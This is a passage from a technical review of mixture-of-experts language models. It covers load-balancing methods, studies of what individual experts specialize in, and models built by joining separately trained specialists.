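The balancing loss can also conflict with the prediction loss, since its gradient pushes tokens away from busy experts even when those experts predict best. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, removed it and gave each expert a bias bᵢ. The layer selects the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is now the score after a sigmoid function. After each batch, the training program changes the bias by a fixed step:

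bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The bias affects only which experts are selected, and a selected expert's output is still weighted by sᵢ. With u = 0.001, a busy expert's bias falls by 0.001 per batch and an idle expert's rises by the same amount. If a token's score is 0.62 for a busy expert and 0.60 for an idle one, the idle expert overtakes the busy one after 11 batches, and its output then gets a weight of 0.60.

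In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 4 percent above average with biases and 72 percent above average with the balancing loss. Perplexity was also slightly better with biases, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the bias method to train its V3 and V4 models, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

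But biases do not solve the problem of small batches. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases using four sequences at a time, perplexity was 8.52, worse than with the balancing loss on the same number of sequences. With 512 sequences, it was 8.08, close to the 8.04 of the global loss. So part of the advantage first credited to biases may have come from counting the load over more text.

### A test with known subjects

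Falke and colleagues compared these choices in a setting where they knew a good division of labour. They trained on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. The model had 32 experts and selected four per token, so each language could have four experts of its own.

They also built a reference router that enforced this division. Enforcing it for every token gave worse results than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. The best version enforced the division only for the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and left the rest to learned routing. It had a lower loss than any fully learned router they tried. As in Mittal and colleagues' experiments with artificial rules, training did not find the best division of labour.

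Falke and colleagues scored specialization by routing purity and balance by utilization:

Purity = average over experts of the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from one language

Utilization = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/n)

An expert whose language-specific tokens are 70 percent Thai has a purity of 0.7. If half the experts process equal shares of the tokens and the other half process none, utilization is 0.5.

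Across 98 configurations, balancing over single sequences forced a nearly direct trade-off between the two scores, while balancing over more sequences allowed both to be high. With enough sequences, the balancing method made little difference, even though two of the four methods assigned tokens with matching algorithms instead of a loss or biases. Capping the number of tokens per expert undid the benefit of balancing over more sequences. The layer drops tokens over the cap, so none of its experts process them, and Falke and colleagues found that stricter caps lowered the highest purity any model reached.

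They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary text, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 each time, but the loss fell as the number of sequences grew, most of all on specialized text such as scientific papers. This supports Qiu and colleagues' result at a similar scale. The purity scores come from an easier problem, since a single token is often enough to identify Thai or Hebrew. Biology and chemistry share most of their words, so a router that separates languages well may not separate these subjects equally well.

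### Why similar tokens get similar experts

The router sees only the hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialization therefore comes from how the rest of the model arranges its hidden states. Their argument begins with a bound on how far the scores of two tokens, with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ, can differ:

‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

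The double bars measure length, and Π keeps only the few directions along which hidden states vary most. The factor ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a difference along those directions. The last term covers all other directions and is small when most of the variation lies in the main ones. Suppose the stretching factor is 2, the hidden states of two tokens differ by 0.1, and the last term is negligible. Each expert's score then differs by at most 0.2 between the two tokens. If the lowest-scoring selected expert leads the next one by more than 0.4, both tokens get the same experts.

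The bound does not hold in reverse, because a router reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps 32 or 128 scores, and very different hidden states can get the same scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Similar hidden states always led to similar scores, but so did some dissimilar ones. In the abstract, they call similarity both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

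The same pattern held for whole texts. Pairs of one mathematical text and one general web text had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and the two texts tended to share fewer experts. This explains how experts can appear to specialize in a subject even if nothing in the router represents subjects.

### What balancing removes

A second result concerns what tokens have in common. Write each hidden state as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is shared by all tokens and the individual parts ξᵢ average out to zero. When scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, and the average weights over a batch of N tokens are roughly

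(1/N) Σᵢ softmax(Whᵢ) ≈ 1/n + (Wμ − mean of Wμ)/n

The individual parts cancel, so the average is even only if Wμ gives every expert the same score. In that case, the shared part has no effect on the choice of experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove this for a simplified balancing loss. In real training, the prediction loss also affects the router, so they expect the router to reduce the shared part's influence but not eliminate it.

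They suggest this could explain Qiu and colleagues' findings. In a micro-batch of biology text, the shared part includes whatever marks the text as biology, and balancing pushes the router to ignore it. In a varied batch, that information belongs to the individual parts, which the router can still use. They did not train models to test this.

Their evidence from finished models is consistent with this but not decisive. The router of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, suppressed the main shared direction in its deeper layers. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, trained without such a loss, showed no such suppression, but they also used a different training algorithm, Muon, which itself changes the hidden states. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, by the same researchers, reports that Muon helps keep the load balanced and that even an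 untrained router spreads tokens well if their hidden states are diverse.

In a closer comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting weights, balancing one with a loss and the other with biases. The average cosine similarity between router rows in the three layers they examined was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. The first model also had a penalty on large scores, so the balancing method was not the only difference. They attribute the similarity to the balancing gradient, which adds a multiple of every token to every row, and argue that it erodes specialization. Similar rows alone are not enough to show this, because a component common to all rows adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights.

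### When routing does not follow the subject

If hidden states determine routing, experts will correspond to subjects only to the extent that hidden states do. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found three ways in which routing differs from what a reader would expect.

A mixture-of-experts model can use quite different experts for two solutions to the same problem. One study collected solutions that 60 models wrote to 30 competition mathematics questions, then ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models. For each text, it listed the most-used experts that together handled 80 percent of the work. It measured the overlap between two texts as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 40 that share 30 experts, for example, overlap by 30/50, or 60 percent. Solutions by different writers to the same question overlapped by about 60 percent, roughly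 as much as solutions by one writer to different questions. Two solutions by the same writer to the same question overlapped much more. The writer's habits thus affected routing about as much as the question did.

Routing on a prompt also does not predict routing on the answer. In the model Ling-mini, paired prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language, used nearly the same experts. Once the model began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not indicate which would happen.

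When processing prompts, the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick deleted 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10 percent, but it rose substantially on text that included the model's answers.

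They think this happens because gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same fixed words, which its last layers are already preparing while it reads the prompt. The effect was weaker when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt, and ERNIE-4.5, a comparable model without reasoning training, did not show it. So deep layers do not always route this way, but measuring expert usage only on prompts can be badly misleading. A developer who used that measurement to choose which experts to delete might find no harm until the model started to answer.

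## What the experts in language models specialize in

Researchers have studied trained models by counting how often each expert processes different kinds of text, examining the neurons inside experts, and altering experts to see what changes. Some report experts for law or medicine, while others find only experts for punctuation or particular words. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

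### Subjects in Mixtral and OLMoE

Mistral AI's Mixtral model has eight experts per layer and selects two for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, counted how often each expert processed text from different sources in the first, a middle and the last layer. They found no obvious pattern by subject. The model used the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, probably because its language is artificial and narrow.

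The patterns that did appear looked more like grammar. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert, and indentation always went to the same experts. Consecutive tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, they had the same top-ranked expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

Later that year, Muennighoff and colleagues found a clearer division by subject in their model, OLMoE. They measured the share of each domain's tokens that reached each expert. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive 12.5 percent in OLMoE and 25 percent in Mixtral. On specialized sources, many of OLMoE's experts received far more or far less than 12.5 percent, and one expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. Tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly. Mixtral's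 experts stayed close to 25 percent on every source.

Even so, the first-layer expert is not a science expert, because most of its input comes from elsewhere. The arXiv papers make up only about 0.5 percent of OLMoE's training data. An expert that processes an average share of all tokens, which is 12.5 percent, would get only about 4 percent of its input from arXiv even if it received every arXiv token.

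Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral shows less specialization because its experts started as copies of one network from the dense model Mistral 7B. Experts that start out the same may stay similar. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) offers another explanation: when a model has only a few large experts, each has to cover more. The paper compares the experts that models use for harmful and harmless requests. In OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the difference was mostly concentrated in fewer experts than in Mixtral. Mixtral differs from OLMoE in both its starting point and its number of experts, so comparing the two cannot show which explanation is right.

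How often the router chooses experts may also affect what they specialize in. In the small models tested in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), experts specialized weakly in topics when the router chose once per sequence, and showed no topic specialization when it chose once per token.

Mixtral's experts process a similar mix of subjects but compute different functions. Liu (2026), in *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, measured how each expert's output responds to small changes in its input, then compared these responses between experts. Identical experts would have a similarity of 1, but the average in Mixtral was between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the layer and dataset. If the experts began as copies, training has since made their functions very different. Experts can therefore specialize without dividing the work by subjects that people recognise.

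Experts can process similar inputs without being redundant. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found in six models that the typical inputs of two experts differed only about as much as nearby inputs to a single expert. Yet in three of the models, adding a token's lower-ranked experts improved the prediction of the next token in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

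### A small group used for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked at groups of experts instead of single ones. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them. An expert was a candidate if it ranked among the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token. The candidates that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains made up what they call the standing committee.

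The committees were small but received a large share of the routing weight. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among three example layers in each model:

| Model and layer | Committee | Share of routing weight | Share if weight were even |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 of 64 | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 of 128 | 50.9% | 2.3% |
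| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 of 64 | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 of 64 | 70.5% | 6.3% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which its designers added so that the routed experts could specialize, but the committee still formed among the routed experts. In OLMoE, the lists of the top eight experts for two domains had an average overlap of 0.87, which corresponds to between seven and eight shared entries.

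These figures are limited because, by default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. If multiple-choice prompts all end in the same way, the last token may be the same whatever the subject, and the model is always about to name an option. Similar routing at that point is weak evidence about routing in the middle of a biology text, as it was when gpt-oss-20b was preparing its fixed opening words. OLMoE also uses its experts fairly evenly on web text, which makes it unlikely that three experts dominate at every position.

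The committee's membership was not very stable either. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of OLMoE with k set to 6 instead of 8, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

Wang, Xu and colleagues checked which tokens repeatedly activated the committee's members in at least three domains. These were mostly words that frame a question, such as "which" and "suppose", and common grammatical words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial jargon were spread across many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while the peripheral experts supply domain knowledge. The evidence for the peripheral experts is thin because it comes from a case study of which experts received which tokens. They did not remove peripheral experts to see whether any knowledge disappeared.

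Wang, Xu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU with committees of experts disabled. The intact model answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and gave no answer to 3 percent. It got 12 percent right with the committee in one early layer disabled and 3 percent right with the committee in one late layer disabled, and in both cases it failed to answer more than a third of the questions. Even among the questions it did answer, the late-layer version was right only about 5 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the deletion disrupted the process of answering more than it erased knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these deletions with deletions of random experts.

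### Unrelated topics in one expert

Text contains far more topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. In *RouterInterp* (October 2026), Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde asked whether the topics one expert handles are related. Under what they call the domain specialization hypothesis, the topics are related, and one expert might handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, the topics are unrelated.

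They give two reasons to expect each expert to handle unrelated topics. The first is that load balancing over small batches pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. The second is that related features would interfere inside one expert. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if several features share the same neurons, but sharing causes errors when those features are active together. Diseases and anatomy often come up together, so they would interfere. Diseases and electronic components seldom do, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with few errors.

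Lasy and colleagues tested this on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that translate a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. For every expert, they did the following:

1. They estimated how much removing each feature would change whether the router selects the expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effect. No feature could belong to two experts.
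2. A language model described each feature, based on the text that activated it most.
3. They sorted the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters and counted how many clusters the expert's 20 features fell into.

A pure domain expert would have a count of 1. If the features fell at random into 50 equal clusters, the expected count would be

50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested in each model. One expert responded both to preprocessor directives in the programming language C and to herbs and spices. Another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

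The experts were therefore much more mixed than the domain hypothesis predicts, though less mixed than they would be by chance. But the count doesn't measure how evenly an expert's features are spread across clusters. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten more scattered over ten other clusters would score 11, even though half of its features concern one topic. A broad subject such as medicine may also cover several of the 50 clusters. The result is strong evidence against experts specializing in one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against experts having one main subject and many minor ones.

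Lasy and colleagues also consider findings that seem to contradict theirs. Other researchers have reported experts that activate more on particular languages, and small sets of experts whose removal switches a model's refusals on or off. These results show that an expert helps process a language or produce a behaviour, but not that it does nothing else. Spanish may make up only a small fraction of what a "Spanish" expert processes, just as arXiv text does for OLMoE's first-layer expert.

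### Experts for words and small tasks

An expert can also look like a subject specialist because subjects have characteristic words. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how often each expert was the top choice for a given word. In one OLMoE layer, the same expert was the top choice for 98 percent of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 80 percent of those of "Holy". Another was the top choice for 91 percent of those of "brother" and 78 percent of those of "daughter", and it was among the three most active experts in that layer on books, where family words are common. In later layers, the choice depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read.

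Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in small tasks, not broad subjects or single words. For each expert, they collected the 20 texts in which it had the largest effect on the hidden state, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. In OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and another specializes in patents and legal citations. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

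A language model tested each label by classifying twenty texts as fitting the label or not. The expert was active on ten of the texts, and other experts were active on the other ten. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 is high only if the label matches most of the texts that activate the expert and few of the others.

Lasy and colleagues ran a stricter test of labels made in nearly the same way and got average scores of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Only 15 percent of their texts activated the expert. This alone makes high scores harder to get, because calling every text a match gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are matches and 0.26 when 15 percent are. More importantly, they point out that Herbst and colleagues took their test texts from those that activated the expert most strongly. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" can correctly describe an expert's strongest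 effects but miss most of the other tokens the expert processes.

When Lasy and colleagues instead based each description on 45 features, the scores rose to 0.49 and 0.60. These longer descriptions often listed several unrelated things, so an accurate description of an expert usually did not describe just one task.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts affect the words one would expect from their labels. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote new sentences based only on the labels, each with a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, these were the second "the" and "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the later word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80 percent of the time,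 but this is unremarkable because the average OLMoE expert goes unselected at 87.5 percent of positions. The experts' contributions to the later words are better evidence that the labels capture something real, though they don't show what the model would lose without each expert.

To support their argument that experts specialize in small tasks rather than broad subjects, they also divided the whole vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this gap is automatic, because merging clusters can shrink the measured difference but cannot increase it. For example, an expert that promotes closing brackets but not opening ones looks ordinary if all punctuation is in one cluster.

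### Meanings and images

If experts responded only to words, the word "bank" would always go to the same ones. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, compared routing for pairs of sentences that use the same word in the same sense or in different senses. An earlier version of the paper, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, gives results for 1,000 pairs in the model DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models. It measures overlap as

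score = (shared experts − number expected by chance) / (maximum possible − number expected by chance)

DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If two selections share four experts, their overlap score, corrected for chance, is (4 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25), or about 0.48.

In all three models, the overlap was lower when the senses differed. The gap was larger in the middle layers and grew with model size. Olson and colleagues caution that DeepSeek-R1 also has far more experts per layer than Mixtral, which could explain finer distinctions. Sentences that use a word in different senses usually differ in topic too, so in a second experiment the researchers kept the sentence fixed and replaced the word with one of similar or dissimilar meaning. The routing again reflected the meaning. The effect is a difference between averages, so individual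 experts could still handle many other meanings.

Experts specialize more strongly in models that process both text and images. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, gave three such models equal numbers of text tokens and image patches. In Qwen3-VL, 462 experts got at most 5 percent of their activations from text. The experts that preferred text were less exclusive, most commonly getting between 60 and 65 percent of their activations from it.

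Hidden states were grouped by subject more for images than for text. Marsili and colleagues compared each of the router's input hidden states with its nearest neighbours. In text, neighbours were more likely to share a part of speech, such as noun or verb, than a source dataset. In images, they were more likely to share a source dataset than a colour or a position in the picture, and datasets from the same domain, such as medicine, overlapped. Related objects that looked different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, also used similar experts. A router that sends similar hidden states to similar experts will therefore separate medical scans from satellite photographs more cleanly than medical prose from legal prose.

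Marsili and colleagues identified some of these experts without running the model on any data. They found the ten words that each expert's row of the router matrix most resembles, and counted an expert as medical if at least nine of those words were medical. In one layer of Qwen3-VL, this gave 23 medical, 44 mathematical and 34 remote-sensing experts. Image datasets from each domain activated the matching group most strongly, though the match was weaker for mathematical text. They then trained the model further on each domain, updating only the matching experts. This worked as well as updating the whole model or better, so updating those experts was enough for the model to learn more about the domain, although the frozen experts may also have contained some knowledge of it.

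### Domain-specific neurons in mixed experts

A study from November 2026 suggests why experts can seem specialized and mixed at once. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the individual neurons inside experts in six models. They scored the importance of a neuron for a domain as

I = √( Σₜ [p(t) a(t)]² ) · ‖w‖

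where p(t) is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on token t, a(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector the neuron adds to the output. A neuron scores zero for a domain if the router never selects its expert there, however active it would have been.

In each layer, researchers picked the 6.25 percent of neurons with the highest scores for each of nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code in up to two formats. The neurons picked for two separate samples from the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 percent. For samples from different groups, the overlap was 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Format also mattered, as the overlap fell to an average of 35 percent between multiple-choice questions and free-form text of the same kind.

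The next question was whether these neurons cluster in particular experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that they had picked for exactly one group and calculated an enrichment for each expert:

F = (domain's share of the expert's exclusive neurons) / (domain's share of all exclusive neurons)

If 40 percent of an expert's exclusive neurons are medical, but only 10 percent of those in the whole layer are, F is 4. They called an expert enriched if F was above 1 by more than chance would explain. The results for four of the six models were:

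| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons in them | Extra share of selections on that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 26 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 20 points |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 14 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 4 points |

The last column compares how often the router selected the enriched experts for text from their own domain and from the others. Experts that held many medical neurons tended to process more medical text, but they also held neurons for other domains. This fits both the preferences that Muennighoff and colleagues found in experts and the mixtures that Lasy and colleagues found.

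An expert can also change internally during training while its role in the model stays much the same. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after only 1 percent of OLMoE's training, up to about 60 percent of expert selections matched those of the finished model. Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's neurons by importance at the first and last saved checkpoints, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the ranking of whole experts changed less than the ranking of neurons. A label given to an expert early in training could therefore become outdated even if the expert keeps receiving similar tokens.

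Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the choice of neurons matters by removing half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they kept the neurons with the highest scores summed over eleven domains, the model solved 4 percent of the problems in MBPP, a test of Python programming. It solved 66.8 percent when they kept the same number of neurons but based the scores on five domains that involve generating text. They selected neurons across all experts, so removing whole experts would not reproduce the same cut.

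### Whether an expert is a narrow component

To remove biology from a model by deleting experts, an engineer needs the deleted experts to do little besides biology and the remaining experts to contain little of it. High usage on biology text doesn't establish either condition, and a label based on an expert's strongest effects doesn't describe its other effects.

Lasy and colleagues' feature counts suggest that most experts fail the first condition. On the second, Zhou and colleagues found that only about 28 to 40 percent of a domain's most important neurons were exclusive to it, and 66 to 83 percent of those were in enriched experts. That means roughly a fifth to a third of the important neurons were both exclusive to the domain and in experts enriched for it. The rest either mattered for another domain too or were in experts not enriched for this one, so deleting the enriched experts would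 damage other subjects and probably leave part of the target subject in place.

The most direct evidence for narrow experts comes from a much smaller model. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a model with about 80 million parameters and 8,192 experts, each a single neuron. Blocking one expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34 percent on relevant prompts, and blocking one for geography lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 percent. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

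In another test, replacing the geography expert's output vector cut the probability of geographic words by 46 percent and changed nothing on unrelated prompts. The "brain" example from the same model could not establish this kind of selective effect. However, the test covered only one expert, and the geographic words kept more than half of their probability.

Single-neuron experts are also an unusually favourable case for specialization, since each can respond to only one direction in the hidden state and add only one direction to the output, whereas an expert in Mixtral has 14,336 neurons. Even so, only about 15 percent of the single-neuron experts were clear specialists in a manual check of the words each one promotes. About 65 percent promoted a mixture of words from different categories.

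## Specialists trained apart and then joined

In the models described so far, experts had to become specialists during joint training. Developers can also train specialists separately and join them afterwards. This approach tests more directly whether specialization survives joint training, because each expert has a known specialty before that training begins.

### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started from Llama-2 7B, a dense language model with 7 billion parameters, and built a mixture of experts from it:

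1. They made three copies of this seed model.
2. They trained each copy separately on one domain: mathematics (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) or Wikipedia (42 billion).
3. In every layer, they placed the three feed-forward networks side by side as experts and added the seed model's own network as a fourth, generalist expert.
4. They averaged the models' other parameters, such as the attention layers and embeddings, on the assumption that these are less specialized.
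5. They added a new router that selects two experts per token, then trained the whole model on a mixture of all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

The scores below, in percent, are for school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of factual questions:

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 14.7 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 58.5 |
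| Mathematics specialist | 39.5 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 37.1 |
| Code specialist | 12.0 | 31.7 | 11.5 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia specialist | 11.7 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| Joined model | 37.1 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 57.1 |

The joined model kept most of the specialists' gains and avoided most of their losses. But these scores don't show whether each skill stayed in the expert it came from. The specialties also overlapped from the start, since mathematics training nearly doubled the seed model's programming score.

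Before the specialists are joined, there is no router, and each one handles its own domain because it is a separate model. After joint training without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert in every domain. The code expert went almost unused, even on code, despite its 210 billion tokens of separate training on code. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used for both code and mathematics. Questions about world knowledge went mostly to the Wikipedia expert. School mathematics went mainly to the code and generalist experts, while a harder set of mathematics problems used the mathematics expert more. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that "domain specialization partially remains".

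They also ran shorter versions of the joint stage, with 10 billion tokens, and froze the experts in one of them:

| Joint stage | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing, everything trained | 29.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| No load balancing, everything trained | 34.6 | 19.5 | 34.6 |
| No load balancing, experts frozen | 34.8 | 18.3 | 34.7 |

Freezing the experts made almost no difference. Sukhbaatar and colleagues infer that the experts were already trained enough in their domains and that the joint stage mainly trains the router and the averaged attention layers. But freezing an expert does not ensure that the joined model keeps the expert's skill. The frozen code expert in the last row came from a model that scored 31.7 on HumanEval, yet the joined model scored only 18.3. This is probably because the router rarely used the code expert, as in the other models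 without load balancing.

Another variant cut each specialist's feed-forward networks into four pieces and built every expert from one piece of each specialist. The average score fell to 22.2. No two of these experts together contain a complete specialist, and 10 billion tokens of joint training did not make up for this.

Longer joint training reduces the value of starting with specialists. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) compares models with eight experts after joint training on 500 billion tokens. One model started from Japanese, English and code specialists plus the seed model, and another from eight identical copies of one network, as Mixtral may have done. The specialists gave the first model an early advantage, but afterwards it improved no faster than the second. At the larger of two sizes, their average scores were 38.6 and 37.4. A third model, which started from copies with half of each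 expert's weights randomly reset, reached 40.3. It also needed less total training than the first model, whose specialists had used an extra 300 billion tokens before the joint stage.

### Routing shares in Nexus

Branch-Train-MiX starts with a router that has no information about the experts. Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Nexus*, gave the router a description of each expert's training data. A separate embedding model turns documents into lists of numbers, and the average over an expert's documents is its domain embedding dᵢ. A small learned network P converts this into a router row, so the expert's score on a token x is

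sᵢ = x · P(dᵢ)

Their larger model joined four specialists, each trained on 40 billion tokens from one source. The seed model's feed-forward networks became a shared expert, and the router chose one specialist per token. Everything then trained together for about another 40 billion tokens. If the router had spread tokens evenly, each specialist would have received 25 percent of every source. The shares that reached the matching specialist were much higher:

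| Source of the text | Share sent to its own specialist |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 69.8% |
| Books | 64.7% |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 63.0% |
| C4 (general web text) | 40.9% |

Gritsch and colleagues attribute the low figure for C4 partly to its variety and partly to load balancing. If C4 makes up 60 percent of the training mixture and each expert processes 25 percent of all tokens, the C4 expert can take at most 25/60, or 42 percent, of the C4 text. In a smaller model, giving every source an equal part of the mixture raised the share of C4 text that went to the C4 expert from 27.6 to 71.1 percent.

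Gritsch and colleagues treat these shares as a good proxy for specialization, since the experts' networks came from the specialists. However, the joint stage, which was as long as the specialists' own training, also updated those networks. As in OLMoE, an expert's neurons may change while it keeps receiving the same text, and some of its knowledge may move into the shared expert.

Like OLMoE's first-layer expert, the ArXiv expert may process mostly text from other sources. In the measurements, it received about 20 percent of C4 tokens. If C4 makes up 60 percent of the text and ArXiv 10 percent, then out of every 100 tokens, the ArXiv expert gets 12 from C4 and 6.3 from ArXiv.

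A joined model can send most code tokens to a code expert and still program worse than that expert did alone. Gritsch and colleagues trained a code specialist, added it to their finished joined model and trained the result on up to 1 billion more tokens, half of them code. The router sent 69.1 percent of code tokens to the new expert. The specialist alone had scored 14.3 on programming tests, but the extended model did only about as well as the original seed model, which scored 8.4. One possible reason is that the extended model's attention layers came mostly from the earlier joined model, which had trained without the code data and scored 2.7.

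Researchers could test this more directly by putting the experts' feed-forward networks from before the joint stage back into the finished model and checking which scores change. If the mathematics score stayed the same, the joint stage had probably added nothing essential to the mathematics expert. Deleting that expert would then show whether its knowledge had also spread to other parts of the model.

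### Specialists that no longer fit together

Freezing the experts keeps their parameters the same but also prevents them from adjusting to one another. Pari, Jelassi and Agrawal studied what happens when specialists diverge too much in *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024). They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small older language model, on mathematics problems and another on code, changing only the feed-forward layers. At various points, they blended the two models' feed-forward outputs in fixed proportions and tested the result on problems that need both skills.

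At first, the blended model improved as the specialists learned. After a certain point it slowly got worse, although each specialist was still improving in its own domain. To compare the specialists' internal signals, Pari and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two models' hidden states for the same inputs, one row per input, with the average row subtracted. Then

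K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

The table K records how similar each pair of inputs is in the first model, L does the same for the second, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables match apart from scale. CKA fell steadily as the specialists trained, and blending worked best when CKA was at an intermediate value.

CKA stays at 1 if one model's hidden states are a rotated version of the other's, so the decline reflects more than a rotation. For the same reason, a high CKA does not ensure that the models are compatible. An expert layer adds its experts' outputs, and adding a signal to its rotated copy can garble both.

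Training a router to weight the experts separately for each token worked better than mixing them in fixed proportions, but the joined model's loss on the combined task was still 1.17, compared with 1.04 for a single GPT-2 trained directly on it. Adding general pretraining text to the specialists' training did not help. Pari and colleagues suggest that specialists exchange inputs and outputs in a common format such as language, instead of sharing hidden states. That would avoid the mismatch between hidden states, although joint training can make agents' language drift too.

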